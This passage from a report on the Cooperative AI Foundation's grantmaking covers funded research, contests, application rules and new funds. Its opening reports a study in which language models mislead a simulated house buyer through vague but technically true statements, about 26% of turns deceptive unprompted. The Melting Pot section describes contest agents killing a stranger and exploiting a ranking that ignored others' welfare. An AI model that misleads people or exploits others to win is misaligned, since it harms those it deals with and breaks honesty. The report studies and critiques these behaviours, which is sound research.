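belief misalignment = (distance from the truth afterwards − distance before) ÷ number of statements by the speaker

Suppose a house has no garage, but the buyer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it has one. After two vague statements about plenty of room for cars, the buyer thinks the chance is 90%. The buyer's belief has moved 0.4 further from the truth, or 0.2 per statement, even if neither statement was strictly false. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations, and the new measure had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.74 for the best of four other measures.

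The eight models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 27B, a Mistral model, and two sizes of Llama 3.1, each size with and without training to follow instructions. All are old as of late 2026, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. When not told to deceive, the models deceived in about 26% of their turns. That figure matches a simpler measure, the average share of statements that the judging model labelled deceptive, so it depends heavily on that model's judgement.

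Instruction training raised the larger Llama model's belief misalignment from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.33 in the nutrition task. The researchers rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1. The original measure is negative when a conversation leaves the listener better informed, so a low rescaled score may mean that the listener learned something true. The scores are therefore safer for comparing models than for judging how deceptive any one of them was. Abdulhai and colleagues write that instruction training often made models more deceptive in bargaining too, but neither Llama model's score rose in that task. The smaller model's score fell from 0.33 to 0.16, and the larger one's stayed at 0.31.

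Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the smaller Llama model on the house task with a penalty for misleading the buyer. Its score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version, a reduction of 77.6%. The model also became worse at selling, with a task reward of 0.40 instead of 0.53. They do not consider this loss significant, though it is about a quarter of the reward. Ordinary training on a filtered set of conversations reduced the score to 0.25 with almost no loss of task reward, which may be more useful to a company that wants both honesty and sales.

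Two other papers fit the plan but are harder to attribute to the grant. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) acknowledges CAIF without naming a grant, and Max Kleiman-Weiner, also at Washington, held a later CAIF grant. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) acknowledges Levine's comments but does not mention CAIF. The two papers more clearly tied to the grant cover negotiation and deception, but they use simulated partners instead of the people CAIF had described, and they do not form a single benchmark of all four abilities.

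### A contest with unfamiliar partners

CAIF also paid for a contest at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference, through a grant to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT. CAIF had close ties to the project. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* page lists Khan and CAIF's research director, Lewis Hammond, among the organisers. Three of the four advisers, Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques, had CAIF grants.

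CAIF counted 672 submissions to the contest from 117 teams. The contest used Melting Pot, a set of game worlds from Google DeepMind that tests how agents behave with partners they have never met. Most of its scenarios involve mixed motives, according to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022). Teams competed in four of the worlds, with 7 to 16 players each. In one, Clean Up, everyone benefits if somebody cleans a shared area, but each player would rather leave the cleaning to others.

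*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes how each team trained a group of agents for each world, which the organisers then mixed with agents the team had never seen. In "resident" scenarios, the team's agents were the majority and had to cope with a few unfamiliar agents. In "visitor" scenarios, they were the minority and had to fit in with a group that had its own ways of behaving. An agent that only ever cleans might be useful as a lone visitor, but a whole group of such agents would earn no reward.

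Scores depended on the average reward of each team's own agents. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, scaled the scores in each scenario so that the worst baseline method got 0 and the best got 1. If those methods had earned 20 and 60, an entry that earned 70 would score 1.25. The final round ran each entry 80 times in each of 51 hidden scenarios. Of the 23 teams that reached the final round, 8 scored above 1.

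The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learning. Its developers wrote separate rules for each world, including ways to tell teammates from strangers and avoid attacks, and refined them by watching how the agents did. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the strangers with poor results, and that this was especially true of hand-written entries. In one scenario, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and then shared its territory. The top two teams also ranked highly because of their scores in a few worlds, and did badly in others.

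The contest was meant to measure cooperative intelligence, which includes benefiting others, but the ranking ignored the strangers' rewards. The fact that 8 teams beat the baselines is therefore only limited evidence that their agents cooperated well. Trivedi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and recommended more varied scenarios, a ranking that teams could not win by excelling in only a few worlds, and several measures of welfare, including the effect on strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest with language-model agents, planned by many of the same organisers.

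## How the application process changed afterwards

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) first fully tested its new application process in 2024. Over four deadlines between January and October, it received slightly more than 350 applications and funded three. In December, CAIF published a review of what had gone wrong and rewrote most of the rules for 2025.

### From submission to decision in 2024

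Suppose the two researchers in the invented reservoir study, in which AI agents bargain over water for different towns, had sent in their full proposal at the third deadline. CAIF's technical staff, or one of the contractors it hired when the staff could not keep up, would have decided whether the proposal deserved outside review. The Grantmaking Committee would then have checked that decision and could have overruled it, a step CAIF added from the third round on after feedback from its trustees. Senior researchers from outside the foundation, most of them unpaid, would then have reviewed the proposal, and the committee would have met again to make a recommendation. Each of the two committee stages added about a week.

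According to its 2024 accounts, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) let its executive team decide only on grants below £50,000. The researchers wanted £150,000, so the trustees would probably have made the final decision. A year earlier, the limit was £200,000. CAIF gave no reason for lowering it, and the date of the change is unclear.

The committee relied on CAIF's advisers, who are senior researchers. CAIF wanted their expertise and did not want to leave the decisions to a handful of people. But the advisers had other jobs and grantmaking was not their main concern, and other researchers sometimes had to stand in for them. Since the committee's members changed from round to round, they had little chance to learn from earlier decisions, and nobody was directly accountable for the results.

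### Why CAIF funded so few proposals

A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, and many of the rest did not match CAIF's priorities. CAIF blamed its own communication, since it had deliberately described the scope as broadly as it could. It probably also mattered that CAIF did little outreach of its own, while general funding sites advertised the call to readers who may never have heard of cooperative AI. But scope can't fully explain why so few proposals were funded, because even if 300 of the 350 were out of scope, CAIF funded only three of the other 50.

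CAIF funded three proposals, none of them as first submitted. One had been revised, and CAIF attached conditions to the other two. Several applicants with promising ideas received encouragement and feedback but never resubmitted. Others took any feedback as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that had almost no chance.

The process took a lot of time, partly because CAIF's policy was to pass a proposal to the next stage when reviewers were unsure, and it wrote detailed comments even on clear rejections. Its accounts show only £2,730 under "grantmaking" for 2024 because most of the work was done by salaried staff or volunteers. CAIF said the work had significantly limited what else it could do.

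CAIF also said it had awarded less than half of its grant budget for the year. It was unclear whether this counted only the three awards, worth about £660,000, or also the roughly £170,000 for two proposals still under revision. The budget was more than £1.32 million in the first case and more than £1.66 million in the second. CAIF's planned maximum of £1.57 million for 2024 is more consistent with the lower figure, but subtracting the £278,142 that fellowships cost leaves only £1.29 million, so the exact research budget is uncertain.

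The foundation's grants to institutions fell from £1.80 million in 2023 to £750,100 in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. It was not short of money, as it ended 2024 with reserves of £2.72 million against a required minimum of about £150,000. The seven early grants account for about £1.39 million of its 2023 spending, so it awarded roughly half as much research funding through the four public deadlines of 2024 as through whatever process came before them.

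### The three awards

The three awards almost certainly went to Michigan, Washington and Harvard, whose grants and payments all imply nearly the same exchange rate, about $1.26 to the pound.

Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman at Michigan received $347,424 for 2024 to 2026 to develop standard measures of how cooperative an AI agent is. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the measures will focus on outcomes, so they will reflect an agent's skill at helping others as well as its concern for them. In the earlier used car example, a seller who immediately drops the price to £4,000 is generous, but the sale creates no more value than it would at £4,500. A seller who notices that the buyer needs winter tyres, and has an unused set in the garage, can make both better off. The project could also help with a weakness of the Melting Pot contest, whose ranking did not account for how the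 other agents fared.

Max Kleiman-Weiner at Washington received $293,574, also for 2024 to 2026, to study how norms of cooperation emerge among self-interested agents and how communication helps sustain them. Part of the work uses simulations of shared resources. Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to a maximum of 100. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake always recovers. If each tries to take 12, the lake is empty in the third month. By then the group has caught 160 tonnes instead of 150, but it can never catch any more. A shared rule against taking more than 10 would be a norm, and the project's aim is to find out when agents arrive at one without a designer imposing it. The 2025 paper on modelling other agents' minds as code may have come from this project.

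Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard received $213,707 for 2024 to 2027 to develop AI support for humanitarian negotiators. To get a convoy through, an aid agency may need an army, a militia and a district council to agree, and may have to negotiate with them again a month later. Standard models of coalition building focus more on the best possible coalition than on how coalitions form over repeated rounds. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects the project to use multi-agent reinforcement learning to find strategies for several goals at once, and language models to extract the important facts from case files. The researchers plan to then test the method with lay users in invented scenarios and with teams of frontline negotiators.

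CAIF's lists, last updated in December 2024 and July 2025, give no results for any of the three projects. All three awards went to American universities, although anyone in the world could apply.

### What CAIF changed for 2025

CAIF replaced the broad scope with a list of research areas, and applicants had to choose at least one. It gave priority to evaluating the capabilities (what an agent can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that affect cooperation. A bargaining agent, for example, may be able to bluff but rarely try. In its guidance for the 2025 call, CAIF said it was unlikely to favour research on agents that all share one goal, on aligning a single AI system with a single person, or on narrow uses such as coordinating self-driving cars. The disappointing rounds were only part of the reason for the narrower scope. In its strategy for 2024, CAIF had already planned to start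 with a broad portfolio, learn what worked and then make bolder bets.

Applicants now began with a pre-proposal of up to two pages, and CAIF invited only a small number of them to write a full proposal. Those applicants would receive comments on both and could reply and revise before the decision. CAIF explained that every successful proposal in 2024 had needed changes, so it made sense to help applicants make them during the review instead of hoping they would reapply after a rejection. To make time for this, it planned two rounds a year instead of four. It also stopped promising feedback to applicants it rejected at the first stage.

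The new early-career track offered up to £100,000 for projects of up to 12 months, carried out mainly by one person. CAIF would consider both the project's merits and how much a grant might help a promising researcher's career. It presented the track as another way to fund more proposals.

Staff now make the final recommendations instead of the advisers. CAIF argued that staff follow the process from start to finish, can learn from one round to the next and are easier to hold responsible. The change concentrates power among fewer people, which CAIF had originally used advisers to avoid. As a safeguard, advisers still review the shortlist and the final recommendations, and can make independent recommendations.

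CAIF also decided to reject weak-looking proposals sooner, even though it would lose some good ones. It acknowledged that this seemed odd for a funder with too few good proposals, but argued that the amount of good research it funds matters more than the opportunities it misses. It expected to save about 40% of the effort in the early stages and use it to improve the most promising proposals.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 pre-proposals include ten that could become fundable with help. Cautious screening passes all ten, along with 40 weak ones, and reviewers then have time to help only two of the ten. Quick screening wrongly rejects two of the ten but leaves reviewers time to help five of the other eight, so CAIF funds five projects instead of two.

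The argument assumes that help often turns a promising proposal into a fundable one, and that quick screening loses few good proposals. The 2024 awards give the first assumption some support, since all three involved revisions or conditions. For the second, CAIF reasoned that exceptional proposals are usually easy to recognise, but it published no data on this. The 2024 proposals offer little evidence either, because none was good enough to fund unchanged. CAIF could test the second assumption by sending a small random sample of rejected pre-proposals to full review.

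### Grantees who became advisers

Several people funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation now have formal ties to it. The foundation lists Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques among its seven advisers and Akbir Khan among its three affiliates.

The four probably had no official advisory role when CAIF first funded them, in 2021 or 2023. In its report for 2023, CAIF described its advisers as an "informal circle" and expected some of them to take official roles in 2024. Any of the four could have advised it informally before then, and the date Khan became an affiliate is unknown.

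A later conflict of interest is also possible. Advisers made the committee's final recommendations in 2024, but CAIF has not published the members' names, so outsiders cannot tell whether former grantees helped judge proposals from their colleagues or competitors.

CAIF's 2025 rules allow advisers, affiliates and contractors to apply for grants. The foundation promises to manage conflicts of interest under its policies and says external reviewers will play "an important role" in assessing these applications. The Charity Commission lists a policy on conflicting interests and another on trustees' conflicts, but does not reproduce either. External review is a sensible safeguard, but it is weaker in a field this small because many qualified reviewers know the applicants.

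CAIF's accounts for 2023 and 2024 report no related-party transactions. This is only modest reassurance, because a grant to an adviser would not normally count as one. The term mainly covers trustees, senior managers, and people or organisations close to them.

### Grants and programmes since then

In July 2025 CAIF published five recent grants, including the one to Doshi-Velez. These are the other four:

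| Recipient | Subject | Years | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | Adapting quickly to new teams | 2024–2025 | USD 150,974 |
| Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | How AI agents acquire goals such as spite | 2025–2026 | GBP 74,344 |
| Sophia Hatz, Uppsala University | Measuring coercive capabilities | 2025–2026 | SEK 639,830 |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | Risks to peace from interacting AI agents | 2025 | SEK 373,000 |

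Vinitsky's project trains an agent to work out its partners' habits after only a few interactions, and gives it a preference for strategies with short descriptions because these are easier to learn. The project tests the agent in Welfare Diplomacy, a game in which it has to form stable coalitions with strangers without letting them exploit it. Vinitsky's proposal was probably one of the two still under revision at the end of 2024, since CAIF dates the grant from that year but recorded no payment to New York University in its 2024 accounts.

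Taylor's project tests whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with that goal. If so, developers might be able to make spite less likely by changing that data.

Only the Uppsala grant is clearly linked to the new rules. CAIF called it the first award from the early-career track, although Hatz was already an associate professor. The Stockholm study may not have come through the call. It aims to raise awareness among diplomats, and CAIF had asked people with educational or advocacy projects to contact it separately.

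CAIF said it had made four more grants in 2025 that it had not yet described, bringing the year's total to at least seven. The 2024 rounds produced three, so the number rose as CAIF had hoped. The four grants in the table were worth only about £270,000 together, but without the sums for the others it is impossible to tell whether total funding also rose. CAIF's website lists no research grant deadline between the one on 18 January 2025 and the following year's joint fund, so the planned second round may never have taken place.

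The PhD fellowships started in late 2024 but did not result from that year's grant rounds. CAIF had mentioned scholarships among its earliest plans and put a fellowship programme on hold in 2023. The first fellowship call drew 150 applications, of which CAIF considered 30% relevant and of high quality, apparently a much higher share than among the research proposals. It chose 16 fellows and gave eight of them full funding.

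CAIF selected 14 fellows from 240 applications for the next cohort, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. It described this as a 35% increase in applications, but 240 is 60% more than the 150 it had reported before. *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, the call now open until 20 December 2026, offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but no longer covers tuition or living costs. CAIF does not explain the cut there.

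CAIF also ran the Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024 as a successor to the Melting Pot contest. Participants built language-model agents for text-based worlds that resemble tabletop role-playing games. The contest drew 878 submissions from 197 participants, and 15 did better than the best baseline agent. CAIF's main aim was to build a community of researchers, with better agents second, so it may care more about the number of participants than the scores.

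The foundation's first impact report, published in March 2025, offers little evidence about which of these programmes works best. Tilli explained that it mostly covers activities and the reasons for expecting them to have an impact. Her summary lists the £657,000 in new grants among the year's activities but omits that this was less than half of what CAIF had budgeted.

CAIF has also since appointed its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, previously at the UK's AI Security Institute, who was due to start in October 2026 (Fernández Ashman, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026). The job advertisement attributed the search for a new leader to the rapid progress of AI and did not link it to the grant programme (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Chief Executive Officer*, 2026).

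The largest call came in June 2026, when CAIF and its partners announced a joint fund of up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. The other partners are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation; Google DeepMind; and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Google's charitable arm also supports the fund. The total is almost twelve times the value of the three 2024 awards, but CAIF has not said how much of it is its own money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists four research areas:

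- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the behaviour of large networks of agents
- systems for identity, reputation and commitment
- ways to monitor and control groups of agents

Applicants to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call run by Schmidt Sciences, could request up to $300,000 for smaller projects or up to $1 million for larger ones, over one or two years. Independent researchers could apply, but they would need a nonprofit to manage the money. Some of the rules resemble CAIF's own. The call's "philanthropic fit" test asks whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, much as CAIF's neglectedness test does. Schmidt Sciences also caps overheads at 10% for the projects it funds.

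The partners said they created the fund because a growing number of AI agents act for different owners and meet on shared networks. Google DeepMind contrasted this with a decade spent making individual models more capable, helpful and safe in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Neither CAIF nor Google DeepMind presented the fund as a response to CAIF's earlier rounds. Two of CAIF's five trustees, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, work at Google DeepMind, which may have made the partnership easier to arrange.

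Applications closed in August, and the partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced them on its blog by late October, and no announcement has surfaced elsewhere.
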